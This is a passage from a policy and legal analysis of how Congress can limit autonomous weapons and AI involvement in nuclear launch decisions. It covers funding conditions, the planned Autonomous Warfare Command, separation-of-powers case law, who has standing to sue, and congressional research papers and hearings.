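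Some judges have inferred approval from appropriations more readily in wartime. In *Orlando v. Laird* (1971), the federal appeals court in New York treated Congress's repeated funding of the Vietnam War, together with its extension of the draft, as approval of the war. Two years later, in *Mitchell v. Laird*, the appeals court in Washington disagreed, reasoning that members might vote for money because they did not want to abandon soldiers already in battle. Congress adopted a similar view in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which forbids inferring approval of hostilities from an appropriation unless Congress specifically says so. It has passed no such rule for weapons policy, but a sentence in the defense appropriation could have the same effect.

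Funding an autonomous weapon makes it politically harder to ban later. Once companies have built factories and units have trained with the weapon, members of Congress with those factories or bases in their districts have reasons to oppose a ban. The Coons-Reed bill and Senator Schiff's bill would both apply to weapons already in service, but imposing a rule at that stage is more expensive and disruptive than setting it before the purchase.

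### Why a one-year condition can outweigh a permanent policy

The policy statement on nuclear launch in the NDAA for 2025 has no end date but does not order anyone to do anything. A condition in an appropriations act usually expires with the fiscal year, but while it lasts, officials who spend money in violation of it break the law and can face the penalties that apply to funding bans.

A dispute over marijuana illustrates the difference. Since late 2014, annual spending laws have barred the Justice Department from using its money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Marijuana remained illegal under federal law, and the department continued to prosecute growers and sellers. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that prosecutors could not spend the money on cases against people who had fully complied with state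 law. In *Yang*, the same court had read the clause on Hmong veterans as only an opinion of Congress. The judges in *McIntosh* also warned that Congress could restore the money at any time and that prosecutions could then resume.

Courts would rarely help enforce a funding condition on autonomous weapons in the same way, because no defendant would be able to raise it. Budget officials and contracting officers would have to enforce it. But they could do so well before any weapon reached a battlefield, since the department would need money to buy the weapon.

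Congress could, for example, bar the use of funds under "this or any other act" to field an autonomous weapon system until the officials named in the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 have approved it. The Army could still develop its tank-hunting munition and test prototypes, but it could not issue the munition to a unit in combat under a waiver from the deputy secretary, because the clause would require the officials' approval. "Any other act" would extend the limit to reconciliation money. Naming the 2023 version would keep the department from weakening the requirement through the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June.

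Like the reporting laws, the condition would miss targeting software such as Maven and munitions that the department classifies as semi-autonomous. To cover both, Congress would have to name the software separately and require notice of exemptions.

The main weakness of funding conditions is that they must be renewed every year. Negotiators can let a condition lapse by leaving it out of the next bill, whereas removing a permanent law takes a new one. Still, Congress often renews conditions for decades. It has restricted federal money for abortion through the Hyde Amendment since the 1970s, and it has repeatedly barred the Defense Department from spending money on nuclear-armed missile interceptors. When Congress misses its budget deadline, a stopgap law normally extends the old conditions along with the old level of funding.

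Yearly renewal would also partly answer Senator Rounds's worry that policy on military AI soon becomes outdated. Appropriators could revise a funding condition every year after hearing from the testing director, and drop it if it had become pointless. But a hostile majority could also drop it for other reasons.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Hegseth plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM, which would give the department's autonomy programs a permanent organization led by a four-star officer. Most combatant commands direct operations with forces that the military services have trained and equipped. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, AUTOWARCOM would have "service-like authorities", which would mean more control over people, money and purchases. Hegseth said at an October panel that it would become the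 department's main buyer of autonomous technology, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*.

The department plans to open the command by 1 October 2027. Until then, a project called Agincourt, led by Defense Innovation Unit director Owen West, will bring operators and companies together to develop prototypes. A 3 December memo calls for plans to name a leader by early January and for work with Congress in December on legislation giving the command its special powers, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

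The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* reports that Congress must still approve the command. A president can set up an ordinary combatant command under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in his first term. But Hegseth wants a command that can buy weapons and manage careers much as a military service does, which will require both legislation and money.

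The Senate Armed Services Committee has offered him part of this in Section 917 of its 2027 bill, which would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, argues that the command would standardize how the services use uncrewed systems, according to Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*. The House is the bigger obstacle. Defense Daily described support for the command in the NDAA as tenuous, citing signals from Mike Rogers, the House Armed Services Committee chairman.

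The detailed public criticism comes from outside Congress and is mostly about organization. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, expects the command to duplicate work done elsewhere. Justin Logan of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that Hegseth has promised to cut the number of four-star officers. Mark Cancian of CSIS prefers an agency like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them to the services. He thinks it would be "a very bad idea" for the new command to run drone operations for everyone, because those operations need close coordination with troops in the field.

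Logan also expects the command to behave like a "sales team" for robotics. Today each service decides whether to propose an autonomous weapon and has to weigh it against tanks, ships and aircraft. A command whose budget and standing depended on autonomy would have more reason to press for quick approvals and narrow readings of the rules on human control. Directive 3000.09 would still apply, and the command's leader could not grant himself a waiver, but he would probably have the rank and budget to pressure the officials who could.

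A lack of money may limit the command more than any rule. Hegseth has said that DAWG would help launch it, and almost all of the group's $54.6 billion depends on the stalled reconciliation request. The department will still need special purchasing powers from Congress, which members could grant on condition that the command publish how many weapons have completed senior review and how many have received waivers. They could also bar it from fielding any weapon that has neither completed the review nor received a waiver.

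## How far the Constitution lets Congress restrict weapons and launch procedures

A president could object that a condition on drone funding or a ban on using AI for launch decisions intrudes on his powers as commander in chief. That objection is weak when Congress declines to buy a weapon, but it gets stronger as a law comes closer to controlling a particular battle or launch order. No court has said at what point it would succeed. Mulligan (2017), a Congressional Research Service lawyer advising members of Congress, reported in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* that he had found no case in which a court struck down an act of Congress for intruding on the president's conduct of military operations.

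### What the text gives each branch

Congress has most of the military powers listed in the Constitution. It can declare war, raise and support armies, provide and maintain a navy, and make rules for the "Government and Regulation" of both. It also controls funding, and no appropriation for the army may last longer than two years. The president is commander in chief and holds the executive power, but must see that the laws are faithfully carried out.

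An early draft of the Constitution let Congress "make" war, but the framers changed the word to "declare." Records of their debates indicate that they wanted the president to be able to repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports on that reasoning. Limits on nuclear weapons are therefore most open to challenge when missiles are already on their way to the United States.

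Under the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced, Congress directed the operations of the army and navy. Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, points out that the framers did not expressly give this power to either Congress or the president. Defenders of the president can argue that the title of commander in chief gave it to him. Their opponents think the title guarantees less, mainly that Congress can't put anyone else at the head of the armed forces.

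Part of the president's control over nuclear weapons comes from Congress. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) cites a federal statute that lets him order civilian agencies to deliver nuclear weapons to the Department of Defense for whatever use he considers necessary to national defense. Congress could amend that statute, and the president would then have to rely on whatever authority the Constitution gives him directly, which scholars disagree about.

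### The steel mills and the *Flying Fish*

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute allowed this, and Congress had earlier declined to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Later courts have relied mainly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done:

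- If Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, he acts in a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority.
- If Congress has forbidden it, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him the power so exclusively that Congress may not legislate on the matter at all.

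No binding statute now stops a president from automating a launch, so a president who did so would be acting in Jackson's "zone of twilight", or from a stronger position if a court read the nuclear statute as permission. The Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions, if enacted, would put the president's power at its lowest ebb. Jackson also counted the implied will of Congress, so a court could treat the 2025 policy statement on nuclear safeguards as evidence against the president, even though the statement is not binding.

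The Court ruled against a president's wartime orders long before *Youngstown*. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the Navy in 1799 to seize American ships sailing *to* French ports. The Adams administration told its captains to seize ships sailing *to or from* them. Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish* as it sailed from a French port, and its Danish owner sued him. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall thought the president might have had the power to order the capture if Congress had said nothing. But Congress had set a narrower rule, so the president's instructions could not make the seizure legal. Little had to pay damages himself, though Congress later reimbursed him.

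The case is useful to anyone drafting a limit on weapons because the order came from the President and the officer who obeyed it was held liable for damages. Mulligan points out a weakness, which is that the laws of that period limited which ships the Navy could capture and not which weapons it could use. The case may therefore show only that Congress can choose the targets of a limited war.

In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court again held a wartime president to a statute, ruling that President George W. Bush's military commissions for terrorism suspects broke the rules Congress had set for military justice. The only modern foreign-affairs case in which a president has defeated a statute is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), about whether passports could list Jerusalem as part of Israel. The justices held that only the president can recognize foreign states and their borders. They did not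 extend that ruling to the use of force.

### General rules and battlefield orders

The fullest argument for Congress's power to set limits is historical. In *The Commander In Chief At The Lowest Ebb*, law professors Lederman and Barron (2008) traced two centuries of laws on the armed forces. They found that Congress had regularly set the terms of battle, and that presidents had until recently accepted such limits as legitimate. They concluded that a president has no general right to override Congress on how a war is conducted, but accepted that Congress can't remove his core power to supervise the forces.

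Other scholars reason from Congress's power to create an army. They argue that if Congress may refuse to build a weapon, it may also build it on condition that the president uses it only in certain ways. The objection is that Congress can't attach every condition it likes to something it was free to withhold. For example, it could abolish the army, but it could not keep the army and make someone other than the president its commander in chief.

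The argument for the president starts from Chief Justice Salmon Chase's statement in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that Congress may pass any law needed to fight a war except one that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The Court quoted a similar passage from Chase with approval in *Hamdan*. The president lost both cases, so neither outcome depended on Chase's view, and lower courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

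Government lawyers have built on this idea for decades. Jackson wrote in 1941, as attorney general, that the president could use troops and equipment as he thought best for the country's safety. A 1996 Justice Department opinion held that Congress may not "unduly constrain" decisions the president thinks necessary for a mission's success in the field. Two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the department claimed that the president alone could decide how much force to use against terrorists, and how and when to use it. In 2002 it compared limiting the interrogation of prisoners to dictating battlefield tactics.

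The department later withdrew or modified several of its opinions from those years. By 2009 it acknowledged that Congress could regulate the treatment of detainees, as Rudesill recounts. Such opinions show what a president's lawyers will claim, but they come from one side of the dispute. For the same reason, Jackson said in *Youngstown* that statements he had made as the government's advocate were not legal authority.

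Presidents also put their objections in signing statements, which they issue when they sign a bill. In 2005 President Bush signed a ban on cruel treatment of prisoners and added that he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief. In December 2013 President Obama signed an NDAA that limited transfers from Guantánamo and warned that the limits could be unconstitutional in some circumstances. Five months later his administration made the Bergdahl exchange without the required notice. A signing statement doesn't change the law, but officials can learn from it in advance which parts the president might ignore.

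Most scholars put the limit of Congress's power somewhere between a general rule made in advance and an order about one fight. A law that weapons may attack people only after an operator has approved each target would be a general rule, while a law that told the Army which hill to take would be an order. Autonomous weapons make this distinction harder to apply because their software also follows rules written in advance. If Congress required drones to stop attacking whenever they lost their radio link, it would be deciding what happened to the fourth tank in the earlier example of the jammed swarm, months before anyone saw the tank. I think this would still be a general rule. The ban on torture also limits in advance what a commander may do in an emergency, and the executive branch now accepts that the ban binds it.

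### Limits that Congress has already set on weapons

In the early 1980s the Air Force developed a missile that an F-15 fighter could fire at satellites, and in September 1985 the missile destroyed an American research satellite in a test. That December Congress barred further tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests, which it had suspended. The Air Force aimed its next test flights at stars and canceled the program in 1988.

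The NDAA for fiscal year 1994, which Congress passed in late 1993, declared a policy against research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon of less than five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It also said the secretary of energy "may not" conduct such research. Congress included no binding provision of this kind in its 2025 nuclear statement. The Bush administration asked Congress to repeal the research limit instead of claiming a right to ignore it. Congress did so in 2003 but still required the Energy Department to get congressional approval before engineering such a weapon.

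Both limits applied before a weapon entered service. Congress has seldom banned the use of a weapon that troops already had. In 1996 it passed a one-year moratorium on most uses of anti-personnel land mines, due to start in 1999. Military leaders opposed the moratorium, and Congress backed away from it before it took effect. Passing it shows that Congress thought it had the power to stop troops from using a weapon, but nobody tested that claim.

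The clauses on land-based missiles are the closest precedent for a rule about launch procedures. Besides setting the minimum of 400 deployed missiles, Congress has for years forbidden the Department of Defense to lower their "responsiveness or alert level", which governs how quickly they can fire, except for maintenance and safety. If a president decided that keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes made a mistaken war more likely, he would have to break the law to take them off alert, or defy Congress on constitutional grounds.

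Members who support that clause can hardly argue that the readiness of nuclear forces is for the president alone to decide. But the clause is a weaker legal precedent than it appears, because recent presidents have wanted to keep the missiles on alert anyway and have had little reason to challenge it.

In 2011 a House bill went further, with a clause that would have limited changes to the strategy for using nuclear weapons. The Obama White House objected that the clause seemed to intrude on the commander in chief's authority, which presidents of both parties had exercised throughout the nuclear age. Congress ended up requiring a report on changes to the strategy. It has tended to legislate on the makeup and readiness of nuclear forces but leave the plans for using them to the president.

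### The bills against nuclear first use

The Senate has voted only once on whether a president needs permission to use nuclear weapons. In 1972 Senator William Fulbright proposed barring the president from using them without the explicit prior approval of Congress, except in response to a nuclear attack or an irrevocable launch. Senator Jacob Javits doubted that this was constitutional. He said Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but he was unsure whether it could tell the president when to use one already there. The Senate rejected Fulbright's proposal by 68 votes to 10.

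Rudesill gives several reasons not to read the vote as a verdict on the Constitution. Twenty-two senators did not vote. Some who voted thought the amendment belonged in a separate bill or gave the president too much freedom with conventional forces. The United States was also relying on a threat to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union's larger armies invaded western Europe.

Markey and Lieu revived the idea in September 2016, while Obama was president, and reintroduced their bill in January 2017. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The sponsors argue in the bill's findings, reproduced in Council for Livable World's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2017* (2017), that the framers wanted the people's representatives, not a single person, to decide whether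 to go to war. In November 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held its first hearing in 41 years on the president's authority to launch, as Singh notes. The sponsors have reintroduced the bill in later Congresses, but it has not become law.

An ordinary statute authorizing force would not satisfy the bill, although Congress now authorizes force that way and has not declared war since the Second World War. The bill would also bar the president from answering a chemical, biological or conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

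The exception for retaliation is looser. A strike counts as first use only if the president orders it without "determining" that an enemy has already launched a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. If warning software reported missiles that did not exist, a president who believed the report could lawfully start a nuclear war. The bill would restrain a president who wanted to strike first, but it would not address the false alarms that worry critics of AI in early warning.

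Mulligan analyzed the bill and found no clear answer on whether it was constitutional. Congress could very probably end the production of nuclear weapons by refusing to fund it. Barring the president from using existing weapons is harder to defend, because it resembles choosing how to fight an enemy. One opponent compared it to ordering a unit from one hill to another. Supporters could reply that starting a nuclear war is much closer to deciding to go to war at all, a decision the Constitution gives to Congress. They have the better argument when the United States would be starting the conflict, but their case is weaker if the country is already under heavy conventional attack, because the president is then defending it.

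Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2019 bill simply declared that US policy is not to use nuclear weapons first. A president would have little reason to challenge it in court because, like other statements of policy, it would not compel him to do anything.

Rudesill proposes a statute to regulate the decision process. It would allow nuclear use when an enemy nuclear attack was imminent or under way. In other cases, officials would have to use the available time to review the options and conclude that non-nuclear weapons were not enough. Rudesill models the statute on the laws on covert action and foreign intelligence surveillance. Presidents once ran both almost entirely at their own discretion, but accepted rules after Congress insisted. He concedes that ordering lethal force is closer to the core of the commander in chief's power than collecting intelligence.

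### A ban on buying autonomous weapons that target people

If Congress barred the Department of Defense from buying any weapon that can select and attack people without an operator's approval of each target, the ban would rest on the powers to raise armies and to spend, the strongest ground Congress has. A president could hardly claim a constitutional right to a weapon that Congress had refused to buy. Even Javits, who doubted that Congress could control the use of nuclear weapons, agreed that it could keep them out of the arsenal.

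The ban would face a practical problem before a constitutional one. The department could buy drones that need an operator's approval and later install software that removes that requirement, and a software update might not count as buying a weapon. Congress could prevent this by adding "modify" and "field" to the ban, which would still regulate equipment.

Banning *use* as well would cover weapons already in storage, but it would give the president a better argument. He might say that American troops were under attack with their radios jammed, and that Congress was denying them the only weapon that could save them. A court that heard the case would have to choose between the *Prize Cases* and *Little v. Barreme*. Congress could lower the risk by allowing such weapons to defend troops from an attack in progress, as several of the 2026 bills do in some form.

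Congress's power over spending has a few limits. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that cut off the salaries of three named officials whom members of Congress considered subversive. Congress could refuse to fund a type of drone, but it could not use the same bill to cut off the pay of a general who had ordered one into battle.

### A rule that two humans must confirm a launch

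How well a rule that "two humans must confirm any launch of a nuclear weapon" would hold up under the Constitution depends on who the two humans are. If the president counted as one, the other could be the officer who sends his order to the missile crews, and the law would change nothing. The table shows the more serious versions.

| Who must confirm, besides the president | What he loses | Risk that the law is unconstitutional |
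|---|---|---|
| Two officers at the point of launch | Nothing, if they check only that the order is genuine | Low |
| A senior commander, who checks that the order is genuine | Nothing, unless the commander may also judge the order | Low |
| The attorney general, who certifies that the order is legal | The power to act on his own view of the law | High |
| The secretary of defense, who must agree with the decision | The power to decide alone | High |
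| Leaders of Congress, who must consent | The power to decide alone | Very high |

The first version would codify what missile crews already do. Congress would be making a rule for the government of the forces, much as it does when it sets an alert level, and the president could still order any strike. His lawyers might object that an officer whose partner had died would be unable to fire. An exception for that case would answer that objection, but it should still require a person to act, or the department could replace the dead partner with software.

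This version is also the most relevant to automation because it would stop the Air Force from replacing missile crews with AI. The Senate committee's ban on AI "decisions" probably would not prevent that.

Proposals to give Cabinet members a role in launches are aimed at a reckless president. Political scientist Richard Betts and law professor Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the secretary of defense confirm that a launch order is valid and the attorney general confirm that it is legal. They suggested doing this by executive order, which avoids the constitutional problem because the president would be limiting himself. Rudesill objects that a later president could cancel the order on his first day, even orally and in secret.

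If Congress imposed the same rule, the president could say that it had given his subordinates a veto over their commander. Under existing law, the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, unless the president directs otherwise. Rudesill's own draft does not require a subordinate's consent, probably for this reason.

A president might also get around a Cabinet veto by firing whoever refused. In 1973 the attorney general and his deputy resigned when Nixon told them to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, and the next official in line did it. That took an evening, which might be fast enough in a slower crisis. But a president facing incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes, too little time to replace officials, and no way to reach the attorney general for approval.

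According to Rudesill, Fulbright's 1972 amendment grew out of a bill that the Federation of American Scientists had drafted. The bill would have required the president to get the agreement of a committee of congressional leaders before ordering a nuclear launch, unless Congress had declared war. Critics called this a legislative veto, which the Supreme Court later banned in *INS v. Chadha*. Some scholars argued that *Chadha* did not apply because it was a domestic case, but a law that used another method would be more likely to survive.

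The Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions is easier to defend constitutionally than any of the Cabinet rules, because it takes no decision away from the president and gives none to his subordinates. It would constrain only a president who wanted an automatic retaliation system, and he could argue that choosing such a system was itself an act of command. Congress could avoid that constitutional dispute by refusing to fund the system.

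### Who could sue

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked a federal court to stop the government from firing nuclear missiles as soon as computers concluded that an attack was under way. He argued that such a policy would violate Congress's power to declare war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the trial judge dismissed the suit because it raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It saw no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts can't give advisory opinions.

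A second challenge to the policy, brought by a California resident, reached the same appeals court in 1988, and Judge Beezer wrote the opinion. A federal court in California later cited that ruling alongside *Pauling v. McElroy* (1960), according to the citation database Syfert. In *Pauling*, opponents of nuclear testing lost because they shared the harm they feared with "all mankind". To have standing, the right to sue in federal court, a person needs a concrete personal injury that a judge could remedy. A danger that threatens everyone equally usually doesn't count.

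Congress can't solve the problem of standing by authorizing any citizen to sue. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury even when a statute grants the right to sue.

People with a local injury can get further. In *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), reported in the Environmental Law Reporter, the court let a group challenge radio towers for a network designed to work through a nuclear war, because its members lived near the sites or used the land. But the group lost its main claim when the court held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war before putting up the towers. Neighbors of a new missile site might also be able to sue over construction, but that would not let them enforce a rule about who turns the launch keys.

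Lawsuits by members of Congress have also failed. In 1999 Representative Tom Campbell and other members sued President Clinton over the bombing of Yugoslavia, claiming that he had violated the War Powers Resolution, which limits how long a president can fight without approval from Congress. In *Campbell v. Clinton*, Silberman (2000) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the members lacked standing because they still had political remedies, such as passing a law or cutting off funding.

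A whole chamber may have a better chance in court when the president spends money that Congress has refused. In 2020 the same appeals court let the House sue over money that the first Trump administration moved to a border wall. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside after the dispute ended, so it is no longer binding. It is still the most promising model for enforcing a funding ban on autonomous weapons, if the majority in the chamber wants to sue.

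Soldiers have a personal stake, but judges have turned them away too. In 2016 a trial court dismissed an Army captain's challenge to the legality of the campaign against the Islamic State, finding that he lacked standing and that the case raised a political question. An officer ordered to do something a statute plainly forbids would have a stronger case. He could refuse and cite the statute in his defense at a court-martial. That might work for a drone operator, but a missile officer would have only minutes to decide, and a court could judge his decision only afterward.

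Companies are the most likely plaintiffs, because losing a contract is a concrete injury. A firm could protest losing a contract to a rival whose drone violated a ban on autonomous weapons. If its own drone fell under the ban, it would more likely argue for a narrow reading. Courts might therefore interpret a limit on autonomous weapons mainly in disputes between the government and industry, with no one representing soldiers or civilians.

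If nobody can sue, the executive branch's own lawyers decide what a limit means. That worries Jack Goldsmith, who led the Justice Department office that wrote the opinions on presidential power and who withdrew some of them in 2004. In *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, written for Executive Functions during the war with Iran, he argues that the present administration is organized to approve whatever the president decides. He cites its lawyers' acceptance of Trump's claim that the country is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. He also doubts that officers would refuse an illegal nuclear order and considers new legislation on nuclear weapons "not on the table" for now.

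Rudesill is more hopeful. He admits that no law is certain to stop a determined president, but thinks clear rules would give subordinates a reason to resist before an order reached them. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger apparently tried to do this without such a law in 1974, when he reportedly told the military to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from Nixon, although historians dispute the details. A statute would have given him legal backing, but how much would have depended on its wording. A lawyer who wants to please the president can interpret "appropriate levels of human judgment" far more loosely than "two officers".

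## What researchers and witnesses have told Congress

Courts rarely rule on limits to weapons or launch procedures, so members of Congress who want to write such limits depend on what they can learn about current practice. Much of the public evidence comes from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, and from officers who testify at hearings. The service explains the rules well but can't say what the Department of Defense does under them in secret, and the officers, who know more, have mostly given general assurances.

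### The paper on autonomous weapons

The Congressional Research Service publishes a two-page paper about US policy on lethal autonomous weapon systems and revises it every year or so. Its main conclusion has remained that US policy doesn't prohibit developing or using such weapons, despite news reports that it does.

The service also says that Directive 3000.09 does not require manual control of a weapon. It quotes a 2018 US government white paper that calls the word "appropriate" in the directive's standard a "flexible term". According to the white paper, the right level of judgment can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

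The service distinguishes lethal autonomous weapons from weapons that a person supervises and can stop. It could therefore write in 2023 that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons, although the Navy had used the Phalanx gun for decades. But Directive 3000.09 counts supervised weapons such as Phalanx as autonomous. A member who relied on the service's definition could easily misjudge which weapons a ban based on the directive would cover.

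The paper's wording on other points has changed since the department revised the directive in January 2023.

| Edition | Does the United States have such weapons? | Question for Congress about development | Reporting laws covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, May 2023 | It "does not currently have" them | Whether to "initiate or accelerate" it | None |
| Congressional Research Service, February 2024 | It "is not known to currently have" them | The same | Notice of changes to the directive |
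| Congressional Research Service, January 2025 | The same as in 2024 | The same | Also annual reports on approvals and deployments |
| Congressional Research Service, March 2026 | Officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether it has developed or is developing them | Whether to "slow or accelerate" it | Also notice of waivers |

The older question about whether to "initiate" development implied that the United States might not have started, while the 2026 question about whether to "slow" it suggests that work is under way. The service doesn't explain the change or claim to know of any such weapon. It may have become more careful about classified programs.

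The 2026 edition also includes the question of whether Congress should restrict the use of these weapons "without human involvement", an example that did not appear in earlier editions. It omits an older question about what position the United States should take in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The service published the edition nine days after Senator Slotkin introduced her bill and a month after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

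Some of the paper's sentences look out of date. It still says these weapons are "not yet in widespread development", wording that predates the department's request for $53.6 billion for drones of all kinds. It also says that a growing number of states and groups want regulation or a ban, but its 2026 count of those calling for a ban, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations, is the same as in 2023.

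The paper presents arguments on both sides without choosing between them. Critics doubt that the weapons can tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military gain, as the law of war requires, and they ask who would be accountable for a mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) covers the same concerns. For the opposing view, the service quotes a second white paper from 2018, in which the US government argued that automated targeting can strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The government wrote it for a diplomatic debate in which it opposed a ban, so Congress would need test results before relying on that paper's claims.

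### Papers on military AI and nuclear command

In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reported that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, in an autonomous weapon. The dispute was therefore about a use that, as far as the public knew, did not yet exist.

The service also wrote that Congress "has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability", by which it meant that no law sets a standard for when a model is reliable enough for a given military use. The statement is too broad as worded, because Congress had already enacted its nuclear policy statement on AI, and the NDAA for 2026 contained enough AI and cyber provisions for the service to cover them in a separate paper, *Cyber and artificial intelligence provisions* (Theohary and Sayler, 2026).

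One sentence in the April paper misleadingly says that the appeals court in Washington undid the California court's injunction by refusing Anthropic a stay. The refusal concerned the other designation, so it left the injunction in place.

The service said Congress could codify the directive, require more notice about autonomous weapons or AI models, or restrict funds for the weapons or for particular uses of the models. It didn't recommend any of these options, as is its practice.

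The Congressional Research Service writes much less about AI in its work on nuclear weapons. Its paper on nuclear command, control and communications describes a network of perhaps 250 systems, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to cost $154 billion to maintain and modernize from 2025 through 2034. The January 2026 edition lists the human role last among four issues for Congress, after management, cost and vulnerability to attack. It describes members' concern that autonomous systems could "authorize" a launch, then quotes the 2022 promise and the 2025 policy statement without noting that the statement is narrower.

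That passage is identical in the Congressional Research Service edition of August 2025. Both editions predate the administration's restatement of the promise in May 2026 and Trump's June memorandum rescinding Biden's guidance.

The same paper describes a safeguard called "dual phenomenology", in which the warning system draws on two independent sources based on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. A fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. The paper doesn't discuss this, but if a single AI program interpreted both streams, a flaw in the program could affect both, and the president might receive the same error as two seemingly independent confirmations of an attack.

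A separate paper on the Congressional Research Service's list covers the president's authority to launch and doesn't discuss AI. It says that, apart from the law of armed conflict, nothing legally prevents a president from using nuclear weapons first. It also lists the current bills on launch authority, including H.R. 8902, which would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before acting on a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war. Judging by their titles, none of the listed bills concerns automation.

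### General Selva and the "robots" remark

The best-known testimony on autonomous weapons came on 18 July 2017, when the Senate Armed Services Committee considered General Paul Selva for a second term as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked him about a directive that, according to WTVR (2017), required a human operator in decisions to take a life. Peters said the restriction was due to expire that year and worried that it could put the United States behind Russia, according to Common Dreams (2017).

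Selva replied that he did not think it was "reasonable for us to put robots in charge" of whether to take a human life. He wanted to keep "the ethical rules of war in place" so that the military did not release robots it couldn't control. He said the danger was "way off in the future" but that the country had to deal with it now.

Peters's question rested on a misunderstanding that the Congressional Research Service has repeatedly corrected. The directive did not require a human operator in every decision to kill. The 2012 version did not lapse in 2017 but stayed in force until the department replaced it in 2023. Common Dreams went further than Peters and told its readers that a human had to control every action a drone took. Paul Scharre published a press note three days after the hearing to give the vice chairman's remarks more context (Scharre (2017), in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs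 Comments on Autonomous Weapons*).

Selva was giving his own opinion of what the policy should be, and he was less categorical than the famous sentence suggests. Frank Kendall, the Defense Department's former head of acquisition, had publicly doubted that humans could always stay in the loop, and Selva told the senators that this argument was "very compelling", according to Breaking Defense (2017).

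Another of Selva's answers at the same hearing bears on nuclear first use. Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, asked whether the United States would strike North Korea preemptively to stop its missile program. Selva said that the option had to be considered and that the choice would be the president's. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Sullivan then asked whether the United States would need Congress's authorization, and Selva answered, "We would." They were discussing military operations in general, but if a conventional first strike needs approval from Congress, a nuclear one presumably does too. Selva was not speaking as a lawyer, though, and presidents of both parties have ordered strikes without asking Congress.

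### The hearing on nuclear launch authority

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met on 14 November 2017 to examine the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. The hearing again came amid tensions with North Korea, which Trump had threatened with "fire and fury". Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said his party feared that an unstable president might order a strike "wildly out of step" with national interests, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Senate committee questions Trump's nuclear authority* (2017). The Republican chairman, Bob Corker, said the hearing was not about any particular president.

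In opening remarks printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Senator Bob Corker said that nobody can revoke a president's order once officers have verified it. Any human check therefore has to come before then. Senator Ben Cardin, the senior Democrat, accepted that a president facing a massive Russian attack would have no time to consult anyone. He thought a conflict with a smaller nuclear power was more likely, and that it would leave time to consult Congress. He said he could not reassure constituents who asked whether a president could order a nuclear attack without any controls.

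General Robert Kehler, who led STRATCOM from 2011 to 2013, testified that the nuclear launch system is "controlled by human beings" and that "nothing happens automatically." He described layers of safeguards and said the military does not blindly follow orders, because a nuclear order must meet the same legal tests as any other. When Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked what would happen if a commander refused to proceed, Kehler said he didn't know exactly.

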